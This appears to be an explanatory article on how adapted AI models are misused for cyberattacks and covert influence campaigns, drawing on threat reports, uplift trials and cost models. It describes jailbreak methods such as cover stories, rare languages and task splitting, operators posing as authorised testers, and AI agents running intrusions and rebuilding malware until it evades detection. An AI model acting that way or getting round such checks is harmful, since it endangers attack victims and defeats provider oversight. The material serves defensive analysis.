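# Safeguards against the use of adaptable AI for cyberattacks and disinformation

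## How adaptable AI models can be misused

General-purpose AI models can write and check software, search and summarise documents, and compose text in many languages and styles. A business, researcher or hobbyist can adapt a finished model to tasks its developer never had in mind. People have used adapted models for crime and deception, including breaking into computer networks and running covert campaigns that present one funder's messages as the opinions of many independent people. Safeguards against such uses include developers' written rules, training models to refuse requests, fixing software flaws, and criminal law. Developers, online platforms, software makers and governments each operate some of these safeguards, but none prevents every kind of misuse.

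### Models, systems and agents

A language model is a program that has learned patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to continue whatever text it receives. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes how the company trained an early one, GPT-2, to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. That text contains translations, summaries, and questions followed by answers, so a model that learns to continue such passages also learns, to some degree, to translate, summarise and answer questions. The model stores what it has learned in its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts to improve the predictions.

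Today's models then go through further training, in which developers reward answers that people rate highly or that a computer can check. At this stage, models also learn to refuse some requests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research by more than 100 experts, distinguishes the model from the system around it. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that adds a chat window, web access and content filters. Anyone who obtains the model alone gets its trained refusals but not the filters.

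An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. For example, an agent asked to fix a fault in a program opens the files, changes a line, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again. The scaffold is the code, tools and stored instructions around the model that make this loop possible. Intruders work in much the same way, trying something, reading the response and then trying the next thing, so agents matter more for cyberattacks than chatbots do.

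### Five ways to adapt a model

The easiest way to adapt a model is to save instructions that the system loads at the start of every session. This requires no programming and no change to the model's weights. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes an operator who used a "master doctrine file" to set the same mission across hundreds of sessions. The mission was a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, and Anthropic traced the campaign to officials of the United Arab Emirates. In another operation, several people shared one agent whose memory files held lists of banned words, approved sources and ways to avoid detection, so none of them had to explain the job to the model again.

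Tools and scaffolds let a model take actions as well as generate text. A scaffold can connect the model to a web browser, code editor or network scanner, split a large job among several agents, and save results between sessions. Attackers do not need to build their own. Anthropic found several groups using PentAGI, a publicly available framework for offensive security work, or similar frameworks.

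Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, changes the model's weights. Some providers offer it as a service, in which the customer uploads examples and the provider runs the training and hosts the resulting model. The customer never holds the weights, so the provider can still inspect both the examples and the later use of the model.

Developers cannot control how people use an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A user with some skill can fine-tune the model to stop refusing harmful requests or delete the code that filters its output. Bengio and colleagues stress that release is irreversible. A hosting site can take down its own copy but not the copies people have already downloaded, and a developer who later finds a flaw cannot make anyone install the fix.

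In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model until the student acquires similar abilities. This does not require access to the teacher's weights. Distillation is an ordinary way to make small, cheap models, and Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have done it with as few as 1,000 examples. However, the student can acquire the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic writes that this happens when another laboratory distils Claude without permission, and that its own experiments produced students with dangerous skills even from exchanges that contained little about dangerous subjects. Anthropic competes with the laboratories it accuses, so it has an interest in making this case, but the mechanism is not in dispute.

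These methods combine. Someone can download a model, fine-tune it, put it in a public scaffold and give it a doctrine file.

### The stages of a cyberattack

Most intrusions follow a similar sequence. The attacker starts with reconnaissance, finding out what systems the target runs and who works there. The attacker then gains initial access through a software flaw, a stolen password or phishing (messages that trick people into giving up their credentials). Next, the attacker moves through the internal network towards something valuable, and finally steals it, destroys it or locks it for ransom.

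Anthropic's report describes an espionage operation that used AI at every stage. Anthropic considers the operator consistent with Midnight Blizzard, a group that public reporting links to the Russian state. The operator used AI to survey email and remote-access systems, compile target lists, build and run the phishing infrastructure, execute commands inside victims' networks, and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. More than 20 organisations, many of them Ukrainian, appeared in the operator's plans or live operations. A human intervened mainly to refine the stored instructions that guided the AI's work.

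A sequence like this gives defenders several chances to stop an attack, since an attack that fails at one stage usually never reaches the next. It also makes it hard to generalize about what AI can do in cyberattacks, because a model may be excellent at finding flaws but poor at moving unnoticed through an unfamiliar network.

### Misinformation, disinformation and influence operations

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the motive of the person sharing it. Someone who shares a false health tip in good faith spreads misinformation. Misinformation becomes disinformation when someone spreads it to deceive.

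An influence operation is an organised effort to sway public opinion by deception, usually with its origin or sponsor hidden. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) emphasises concealment of who is behind the effort and what they intend. The content need not be false. In Kenya, a single operator had Claude write posts in batches of exactly 50 and told it to make them look like spontaneous public comment. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The deception lay in who seemed to be speaking, and a fact-checker would have found little to correct.

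Disinformation operations also have stages, which include planning, content, fake accounts and distribution. Anthropic described a platform aimed at Malaysian voters that covered all four. The operators, whom Anthropic linked to a technology company in Istanbul, used census and electoral data to plan messages about race, religion and royalty for each of the country's 222 parliamentary constituencies. They ran a fake news site that rewrote real reporting under invented bylines, and they fabricated dossiers on an opposition politician. They also managed about a thousand fake accounts on X, each of which behaved like an ordinary user for a while before joining the campaign. A dashboard let them set how many artificial views a post should receive.

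Very little of this content seems to have reached real people. Anthropic placed the operation in Category Two of the Breakout Scale, which uses six categories to rate how far influence operations spread across platforms and audiences. Category One covers content that stays within one community on one platform. This operation ranked one level higher because it used several platforms, but there was no sign that genuine communities had picked up its material. By contrast, a Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic reached Category Four, largely because it had a radio station.

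Hacking and covert persuasion campaigns use much of the same infrastructure. *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023), by two researchers then at Meta, proposed one model of phases for both. According to a summary on CPS-VO, a website for security researchers, titled *Meta Proposes Revamped Approach to Online Kill Chain Frameworks*, one model can work for both because anyone running a campaign online needs at least an internet address, an email address or a phone number, and some way to hide them. Investigators can look for those traces in both kinds of campaign.

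### One request and the safeguards in its way

Suppose that someone asks an agent to find a weakness in a company's staff login page and use it to get in.

The developer's usage policy forbids this unless the company has agreed to it. The policy blocks nothing by itself, but it defines what the other safeguards should look for and gives the developer grounds to close the account. Another safeguard, verified access, may apply before the request arrives. A provider using it reserves its strongest cyber capabilities, or looser safeguards, for users whose identity and work it has checked, so an anonymous customer gets a weaker model or one with stricter safeguards.

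The request then goes through a classifier, a smaller automated system that labels requests or outputs so that the provider can block some of them. If the request passes, the model may still refuse, because its developer trained it to. Users try to get past both safeguards with prompting techniques called jailbreaks. They invent a cover story, switch to a language that was rare in the training data, or split the task into parts that look harmless individually.

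Dual use is a problem for both classifiers and models because the same help is useful to attackers and defenders. A security tester hired by the company would send the same request as an attacker, word for word. Blocking the tester's request would be a false positive, a legitimate request that a safeguard wrongly stops. Influence operations raise the same problem with even more routine requests. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a case in which the people behind a network of fake personas asked ChatGPT to extract usernames, remove hyperlinks and format data for worksheets, all requests that no sensible filter would block.

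Providers monitor accounts to detect misuse that single messages do not reveal. Their investigators examine days or weeks of activity for what OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes as "patterns of threat actor behavior", and ban the accounts they judge to be malicious. Operators respond by changing accounts. One producer of fake news in Bangladesh rotated through 29, and a French-speaking hacktivist worked for a month with access keys stolen from paying customers, which made the hacktivist's traffic look like theirs. A provider also sees only the activity on its own models, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use different AI models at different points in the same operation.

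If the agent does produce a working attack, the outcome depends on people who have never seen the request. The software maker may already have fixed the flaw, or the company's own security staff may notice the intruder. If the request had been for 50 fake posts, it would be up to the social media platform to remove the accounts. Anthropic points out that the model provider can see an influence operation being prepared but loses sight of it once it goes live, which is roughly when the platform first sees it.

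Governments can back up these safeguards by prosecuting or sanctioning attackers and setting rules for developers. They can also reach people who have never opened an account with a provider. This matters because someone who runs an open-weight model at home faces far fewer safeguards. The provider's access check, classifier and monitoring are absent, the usage policy is only a licence condition that nobody is present to enforce, and the trained refusals last only until the user removes them.

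Bengio and colleagues recommend layers of safeguards, or "defence-in-depth", because each layer is imperfect. How much protection the layers add depends on whether they fail against the same requests. If three layers each stopped nine in ten harmful requests and failed independently, one request in a thousand would get through, compared with one in ten if the same disguise worked against all three. Splitting a task into innocent-looking parts is one such disguise, since it can get past both a classifier and a model's training. Repairing a software flaw, by contrast, prevents attackers from exploiting it however they phrase their requests to the model.

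### From GPT-2 to restricted models

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but declined to publish the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI feared that people would use it to generate misleading news articles, impersonate others, and automate spam and abusive posts. It published a version with 124 million parameters instead. In May it adopted what it called staged release, in which it would publish larger versions one at a time, with time in between to study each. It released a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November.

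The decision drew objections. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, an essay published on the fast.ai website the next day (2019), made a case for releasing the model and argued that judging the danger requires people from several disciplines and knowledge of how related fields have handled such questions. OpenAI called the policy an experiment and never claimed it would contain the technology. It aimed to limit who could reproduce the model at first and to allow time for discussion. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model.

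Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had selected the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the text written by the full-size GPT-2, but the company thought a working system would need to catch at least 99.9%.

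OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model anyway, because readers found its text barely more credible than that of the version already public (6.91 against 6.72 on a ten-point scale) and because it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse" in nine months. That lack of evidence is less reassuring than it sounds. GPT-2 was poorly suited to propaganda, since it produced a reasonable passage only about half the time even on familiar topics, and a company cannot monitor how people use a model once it has published the weights.

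A developer can monitor how people use models that run on its own servers. In February 2024 OpenAI issued its first public threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors*, after working with Microsoft to close the accounts of five groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had mostly used its models to translate, look up public information and fix code. OpenAI judged that the models provided little uplift, which is how much more an actor can do with a model than with other available tools. By September 2026, however, the model was carrying out or coordinating the attack in most of the cyber operations that Anthropic described. Anthropic chose those cases because they were notable, so they are weak evidence of how common such attacks are.

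In 2026, a developer again withheld a model, this time over concerns about hacking. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, and its Mythos models were still closed to the general public that September.

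## How AI lowers the cost of a cyberattack

Criminals who break into computers for money have to decide which targets are worth the effort. A small firm may be easy to break into, but an attacker who needs a week to do it can probably earn more elsewhere. AI affects that decision mainly by cutting the hours of skilled work an attack takes.

### The attacker's sum

An attack for profit is worth attempting when

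*p* × *V* > *L* + *C* + *E*

where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is the payoff from a success, *L* is the cost of the attacker's labour, *C* is the cost of computing, and *E* is the expected penalty (the chance that the police catch the attacker, multiplied by the cost of the punishment).

In an invented example, an attacker has a 1% chance of extorting $30,000 from a small company, so an attempt brings in $300 on average. Doing it by hand takes 40 hours, and the attacker values an hour at $50. With an AI agent, it takes 2 hours plus $50 of computing. The comparison below leaves out the penalty for now.

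| | By hand | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one attempt | $2,000 | $150 |
| Average return from one attempt | $300 | $300 |
| Smallest payoff that justifies an attempt | $200,000 | $15,000 |
| Attempts in 2,000 hours of work | 50 | 1,000 |
| Expected successes in that time | 0.5 | 10 |

An attacker working by hand loses an average of $1,700 per attempt, so attacking the company isn't worthwhile. With the agent, the attack is profitable as long as the expected penalty is below $150. The smallest payoff that justifies an attempt is the cost divided by the chance of success. It falls from $200,000 to $15,000, so every victim who could pay an amount in between becomes a potential target. This drop comes entirely from the lower cost of an attempt, since the victims' wealth and the chance of success stay the same. Even if the agent succeeded only half as often as the person, the attempt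 would still break even before any penalty.

*Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a laboratory prototype in which a language model wrote the malicious code during the attack and composed ransom notes that mentioned the victim's own files. A complete run used 23,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and cost about $0.70 at OpenAI's prices for GPT-5. Ransomware gangs were collecting more than $2 million on average by 2025 and preferred large victims. The paper argues that automation removes the shortage of skilled staff and so makes small victims profitable. However, the $0.70 covers only computing, and someone still has to negotiate, collect the money and launder it.

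The strongest models cost more to run because they need a lot of computing, especially when they run for a long time. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, argues that this expense could help attackers more than defenders. A defender may be unable to afford the best AI for every system it protects, while an attacker can spend the same money on one part of one network.

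AI does much less to increase the payoff from an attack. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the experts whose estimates went into the model agreed that ransoms depend on the victim's ability to pay, backups and insurance. A firm with $10 million to $50 million in revenue can pay only a limited amount, however skilled the attacker is. AI might help a gang find the most embarrassing files or read a victim's accounts more accurately, but the experts expected only modest gains from this. Anthropic concluded the same from its own cases, writing that autonomy reduces the attacker's costs "while leaving potential payoffs largely unchanged".

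If costs fall and payoffs do not rise, there should be more attacks on smaller victims. Findings from the yearly data breach study by Verizon, an American telecoms company, are consistent with this. According to a summary in the National Law Review, ransomware increased in 2025 and featured in 48% of all breaches, while ransom payments declined. These figures are not conclusive, because victims who keep better backups and refuse to pay would produce the same pattern.

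### What attackers have automated

Most of the detailed evidence about real attacks comes from Anthropic, which labels each group it finds with a code beginning GTG. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes an early case in which one criminal used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against at least 17 organisations in about a month, including hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal directed the work throughout, while Claude scanned for weak points, helped during live break-ins, and read the stolen financial records to work out how much to demand. The ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000.

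Three months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described an operation by GTG-1002, which the company identified as a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The operators chose about 30 targets and posed as employees of a security firm carrying out authorised tests. Their framework split the job into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on their own, and gave them to several copies of Claude. People approved the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of what to steal. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and exploring the network behind it, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work.

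Ten minutes of human time would be a dramatic fall in the labour an attack requires, but the estimate somewhat understates the human work. It leaves out the time spent building the framework. Anthropic also based it partly on the number and speed of requests, which can exaggerate the AI's share of the work because an agent may run hundreds of commands where an experienced intruder would run ten. People also had to spend time checking everything Claude reported, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that did not work or "discoveries" that were already public.

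Outside researchers had broader doubts. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group asked why attackers could get models to comply 90% of the time when everyone else had to put up with "ass-kissing, stonewalling, and acid trips". The independent researcher Kevin Beaumont said the attackers had invented nothing new. Ars Technica also asked how useful the automation was if only a handful of the 30 attacks succeeded. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reported that experts disagreed about how autonomous the operation was.

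The low success rate is the weakest of these objections. An attacker can tolerate many failures if each attempt is cheap, and a spy agency may be happy with a few successes against governments and large technology companies. The lack of evidence is more serious. A columnist at the trade publication SC Media pointed out that disclosures of state espionage usually come with statements from governments and victims and with independent analysis, none of which had appeared a day after Anthropic's announcement. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also noted that Anthropic had published too little for others to evaluate its claims. The 80 to 90% figure is therefore Anthropic's own estimate, based on records that only Anthropic can see.

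Anthropic published its next set of cases in September 2026 and reported that criminals and lone activists were using similar methods. All of these attackers used models on general sale, and none used the restricted Mythos models. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* repeats the company's account without independent confirmation.

**GTG-20006** is the group Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard. Spies traditionally write their own malware, use it until security products detect it, and then have to write more. This group automated the rewriting. Its AI agents checked whether security products were detecting the malware, and when one did, they altered and rebuilt the code until none did. They then placed the new version on servers, ready for use. Each new detection used to require more programming from an attacker, but here it required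 mostly computing. Anthropic writes that capable attackers can now outrun new detections "at least in theory". Other automated jobs renewed stolen login tokens and copied victims' cloud storage on a schedule, with nobody present. A person still chose each target. The group often targeted drone makers, and it stole the complete development kit for one drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart.

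Microsoft (2026) provides some outside support for this case. It investigated a part of the campaign in which the group tampered with hotel Wi-Fi networks to reach guests, and it also concluded that AI supported "a significant portion" of the operations. Its analysts examined the malware directly and found that one program contained full comments explaining each choice, including how to avoid Microsoft's own detection. This suggested to them that AI may have helped write it. Anthropic and OpenAI helped with Microsoft's investigation, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

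**GTG-50014** is a set of criminals whom Anthropic suspects of being affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One of them ran a system that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside by mistake. Another broke into a software company, took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, and copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of that work. In another case, starting with one stolen developer token, an affiliate gained full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

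An expert used to have to spend time working out how each new victim company had arranged its systems. These criminals gave Claude a general goal, such as finding customer data, and left the details to it. Anthropic writes that they often did not understand the systems they were stealing from. AI seems to have done less to reduce the criminals' expected penalty. The affiliate who searched the apps left the address of a server and several credentials exposed, a kind of mistake that helps investigators.

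**GTG-10007** automated an earlier stage, the search for software flaws. Anthropic traced the group to Chinese-speaking operators, probably in the city of Changsha, two of whom were undergraduates. Their AI agents took apart the software of security products and network equipment, guessed where flaws might be, wrote code to exploit them and tested it on a laboratory copy. The agents kept repeating these steps even while the operators were away. In one month, one such workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. Anthropic says the group confirmed several in its own laboratory, but does not say how many worked in total.

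The economics of finding flaws differ from those of breaking in, because a working exploit is a fixed cost that the attacker can spread over every target running the same software. If an exploit costs $10,000 to develop (another invented figure), it adds $10,000 to an attack on one organisation but only $200 to each of fifty attacks. The saving lasts until the software maker issues a fix and customers install it, so faster patching reduces the number of targets. GTG-10007 targeted roughly fifty organisations, with people stepping in mainly to develop the tools, read the results, and take over once an automated attack or a weak password had opened a way in.

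**GTG-50029** is the French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) who used stolen access keys. In spring 2026, acting alone, this person targeted 42 parties, media outlets, think tanks and their suppliers in Europe, and breached at least 14 of them. Claude helped develop and debug an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress, and the exploit worked on at least four sites. Agents also copied about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, including people's political opinions. The hacktivist then published a search engine containing tens of millions of rows of stolen personal data, which let anyone look up people connected with the targeted movement. The owners of the stolen keys paid for the computing, so *C* was close to zero.

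This attack involved no ransom, so *V* stands for the value the hacktivist placed on the exposure. The labour term still applies. Many people with a political grudge would never spend months learning to break into networks, so reducing the labour an attack requires may matter more for them than for professional criminals, who already have the skills.

### What people still decide

In all these campaigns, people chose the targets or the kinds of target, reviewed the results and decided what to do with the stolen data. More autonomous attacks are not necessarily more harmful. Anthropic adds that in several of its most serious cases, a person directed every step.

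Attackers may have a practical reason to choose the target themselves, besides the importance of the decision. In an experiment reported by CTech, an Israeli technology news site, AI agents attacked quickly and cheaply when researchers gave them a specific target. When researchers gave them a broad environment and no target, their success rate fell sharply and each successful breach cost two to two and a half times as much. Some agents tried many lines of attack without pursuing any of them properly, and others kept trying variations of a method that had already failed. Human researchers usually notice a dead end sooner, so a few minutes of their guidance can save a good deal of computing.

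Bengio and colleagues had reached a similar judgement early in 2026. According to TechInformed's *AI still can’t run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, they described agents that ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had already done and failed to recover from simple errors, and they concluded that fully autonomous attacks remained limited. That was a fair reading of the research at the time, but attacks have since become more autonomous. The cases Anthropic published in September include multi-agent systems that worked against several victims in parallel for hours or days with little supervision, although a person had set the goals for each system.

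### The 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is the largest attempt to count such attackers rather than just describe a few notable ones. Guru, Moix and Klein, who work for Anthropic, studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods that security teams use as a common vocabulary, and recorded 13,873 observations.

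Of the 832 accounts, 574 (69%) used Claude to prepare for attacks by developing capabilities, nearly always malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, moving from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Over the year, use shifted towards work done after a break-in. Searches for valid accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, while phishing fell by 8.6% and capability development by 12%.

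Guru and colleagues also gave every account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds terms for the attacker's profile, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Risk formulas in security usually multiply their terms instead, so a zero in any term makes the whole risk zero. With addition, someone who builds working malware can score quite highly even with no known victim. That suits a company looking for accounts that deserve attention, but it also means, as Guru and colleagues state, that a high score does not predict a successful attack.

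The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. The paper interprets this as a sign that AI is helping attackers do more dangerous things, but the rise could have several other causes.

The most obvious limitation is selection bias. Anthropic could ban only the accounts it noticed, and Guru and colleagues then kept only those with enough detail to match against the catalogue. The sample therefore excludes careful attackers who looked like ordinary customers, and everyone who used another company's model or an open-weight one. An attacker may also prepare with Claude, then move through the network with conventional tools or a different model. The 6.5% therefore measures the visible use of Claude among people Anthropic caught, not the share of attackers who use AI inside networks.

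Better detection could produce the trend even if attackers had not changed. Suppose Anthropic caught 100 minor offenders in each half of the year, but caught 50 serious ones in the first half and 127 in the second because its investigators had improved. The serious share would rise from 33% to 56%. These numbers are invented, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the real rise. They cite the growth in attackers' work inside networks as evidence that behaviour changed too. That evidence is limited, because detection tuned to spot this kind of work would also find more of it.

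Anthropic designed the score, which draws on the company's own safety classifiers. The model's contribution counts towards the score, so a more capable Claude would raise scores even if the same people made the same requests. Techniques used inside a network also carry the most weight, so the finding that they go with high scores partly follows from how the score is weighted. Guru and colleagues tested for one form of circularity by removing attackers' technical skill from the score, and the ranking of accounts barely changed, with a correlation of 0.96. Nobody outside the company has rescored the accounts.

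The finding about skill is more robust because it depends on a count of techniques, not on the risk score. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter summary of the study, reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. GTG-1002 used 30, no more than some low-risk accounts, but received the maximum risk score of 100. Its scaffold set it apart by letting Claude carry out one stage after another without waiting for a person.

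### Familiar attacks at a lower price

AI-assisted attacks mostly use familiar methods. Anthropic describes the attacks in its September cases as familiar types, such as phishing, stolen passwords and unpatched equipment. Verizon worked with Anthropic on its 2026 study, and TechTarget reports that less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions they examined involved uncommon techniques. According to News Times' *AI-related data breaches surging, Verizon report says* (2026), Verizon concluded that AI was mainly "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect", and warned that this might soon be out of date. Verizon drew on the same data as Guru and colleagues, so its conclusion should not count as an independent finding.

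OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had banned Russian-, Korean- and Chinese-language accounts that were developing malware or phishing messages. It found no evidence that its models had given them new offensive capabilities. The models refused openly malicious requests, but the users asked instead for individually harmless pieces of code and probably assembled them elsewhere. The operators of the Chinese-language accounts wanted speed and better translations, which OpenAI described as "incremental efficiency".

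These findings rule out the claim that AI had by then given attackers weapons that defenders had never seen. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that AI lowers the cost of an attack, because a technique doesn't have to be new to become less work. If AI cuts the time a twenty-year-old technique takes from forty hours to two, it makes as many new victims worth attacking as a new two-hour technique would. Defenders benefit somewhat when attackers use familiar techniques, because the familiar remedies still work where someone has applied them.

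OpenAI's finding is also dated, because its cases involved people who asked a chatbot for code and ran it themselves. Many of the attackers in Anthropic's 2026 cases had agents run the code for them. Both companies have an interest in how they report misuse. OpenAI looks safer if its models give attackers little extra help, and Anthropic's accounts of formidable misuse also make Claude look capable.

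Anthropic's cases are weaker evidence than they first appear for its boldest claim, that sophisticated attacks no longer need sophisticated attackers. GTG-20006 seems to be a state intelligence operation. One of the students in GTG-10007 had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. Even the lone hacktivist may have been very good already. Anthropic never saw what any of these people could do without AI, so it could not measure uplift, the difference AI made to their abilities.

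### Independent measurements of uplift

The standard way to measure that difference is a randomised trial, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, commissioned one from the research organisation RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 157 people, from novices to technical users, tried to complete three chains of attack on practice systems. Half of them had access to leading chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

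AI made little clear difference. On the easiest chain, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants. On the harder chains, almost everyone failed, with or without AI. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, but most of the results, including this one, were not statistically significant, so chance could explain them. Novices gained most on the opening questions, so the chatbots may have helped mainly by getting people started and keeping them from giving up. The chatbots also refused requests from half of the participants with AI, many of whom had to rephrase their request three times or more.

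The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and its results were out of date before RAND published them in May 2026. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which several of the same researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models on sale in April. Claude Code solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no real hacking knowledge, and intervened only when a process got stuck. The trial's human participants had eight hours and mostly failed the harder challenges, even with a chatbot's help.

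With the chatbot, a person still had to understand each suggestion, carry it out and report back what went wrong, whereas the agent did all of this itself. At the hypothetical wage of $50 an hour, eight hours of human effort would cost the attacker $400 and would usually fail, while the agent needed a few dollars of computing and hardly any human attention. The retest also weakens Tentler's doubt about GTG-1002, since ordinary researchers using ordinary prompts got an agent to carry out whole attack chains.

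In the retest, however, Sperisen and colleagues measured what the agent could do and did not run a second trial with novices, some of whom might struggle even to install it. At least once, a model used progress that a different model had left on the target system, which made its task easier. Most importantly, nobody was defending the practice systems.

AI also appeared to help in a 72-hour contest described in Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. About 73% of the 120 teams with AI agents solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the 958 human-only teams. The advantage was largest among the lower-ranked teams, as it was among RAND's novices. But the teams chose whether to use AI, and those that set up an agent may have been more motivated than the rest.

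The AI Security Institute tracks the length of cyber tasks that leading models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the institute's February 2026 estimate that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, or growing nearly sixfold a year. Three months earlier, the institute had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. The cost of a given level of ability is also falling. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that freely downloadable models reached that earlier frontier performance at a fraction of the cost. Both findings are about models working alone, and how much an attacker gains also depends on what they could already do.

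*The Offensive Frontier*, by the consultancy Booz Allen, found that only 1 of the 18 models tested could carry out a complete attack, although many of the others could find flaws, write exploits and break into systems. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services to the American government, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger. Its point about partial automation is still sound, because an attacker who has to do only one stage by hand has saved most of the labour.

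These tests are poor measures of the chance of success, *p*, against a company whose staff are watching for intruders. An agent that tries the same failing method fifty times on an unattended practice system wastes a little money. On a monitored network, it would probably set off an alarm, which would lower the chance of success and raise the chance of a penalty. Sperisen and colleagues recommend tests in which human defenders can detect the agent and fight back, but these are expensive to build, and the results would depend on the defenders' skill.

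## How AI changes influence operations

Unlike a cyberattack, which can succeed unnoticed, an influence operation needs an audience. Its operators have to write the material, run accounts or websites that seem to belong to someone else, get the material in front of readers, and change those readers' minds. AI has made the writing very cheap and the accounts somewhat easier to run, but it has done much less to bring in readers. Most of the material in the influence operations that Anthropic described in September 2026 drew little or no response from real people.

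### What a post costs

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, compared paying people to write social media posts with paying them to review a language model's drafts. Reviewing is cheaper when

(*w* / (*k* × *n*) + *c*) / *u* < *w* / *n*

where *w* is the hourly wage, *n* is the number of posts a person writes in an hour, *k* is how many times faster that person can review a draft than write a post, *c* is the computing cost of a draft, and *u* is the share of drafts good enough to use. The right-hand side is the cost of a handwritten post. On the left, the operator pays for reviewing and computing on every draft, including the rejects, so dividing by *u* gives the cost of a usable post. Computing costs so little that the condition comes down to roughly *k* > 1/*u*. If reviewing is five times faster than writing, the model saves money as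 long as more than one draft in five is usable.

In a hypothetical example, a writer who earns $20 an hour and writes 10 posts in that time produces them at $2 each. A reviewer on the same wage who checks 50 machine-written drafts an hour lowers the cost to $0.40 per post, a saving of 80%, if every draft is usable. If only half are usable, each usable post costs $0.80. If only 10 are, the cost is $2, the same as for the human writer.

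Musser took wages and workloads from job adverts and press reports about Russian propaganda outfits, mainly the Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg. Their writers earned $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and produced 5 to 25 posts an hour, so an average post cost about $0.44. The computing for an AI draft cost at most $0.024. Musser had little evidence on how quickly people review drafts, so the analysis used a range from studies of programmers and assumed that reviewing was 2 to 10 times as fast as writing. Across 10,000 random combinations of these figures, AI began to save money, on average, once about 25% of its drafts were usable.

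If 75% of the AI-written posts were usable, an operator would save about $3 million on a campaign of ten million posts, roughly two-thirds of the cost of writing them, though the plausible range was $430,000 to $9.4 million. Some governments operate on that scale. Musser estimated from Twitter's data that Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey were each tied to accounts with a combined total of at least 15 million posts.

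A provider can push the cost back up by banning accounts. Musser assumed that each ban would take between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time to overcome, at an average cost of about $7. At that cost, a provider would need about a 4% chance of catching the operator on each output to make handwritten posts cheaper. This works only if the operator has no other model to use. If 70% of an open-weight model's drafts were usable, compared with 75% of the provider's, the operator would eventually switch to it, and monitoring could add no more than about $740,000 to the cost of the ten-million-post campaign.

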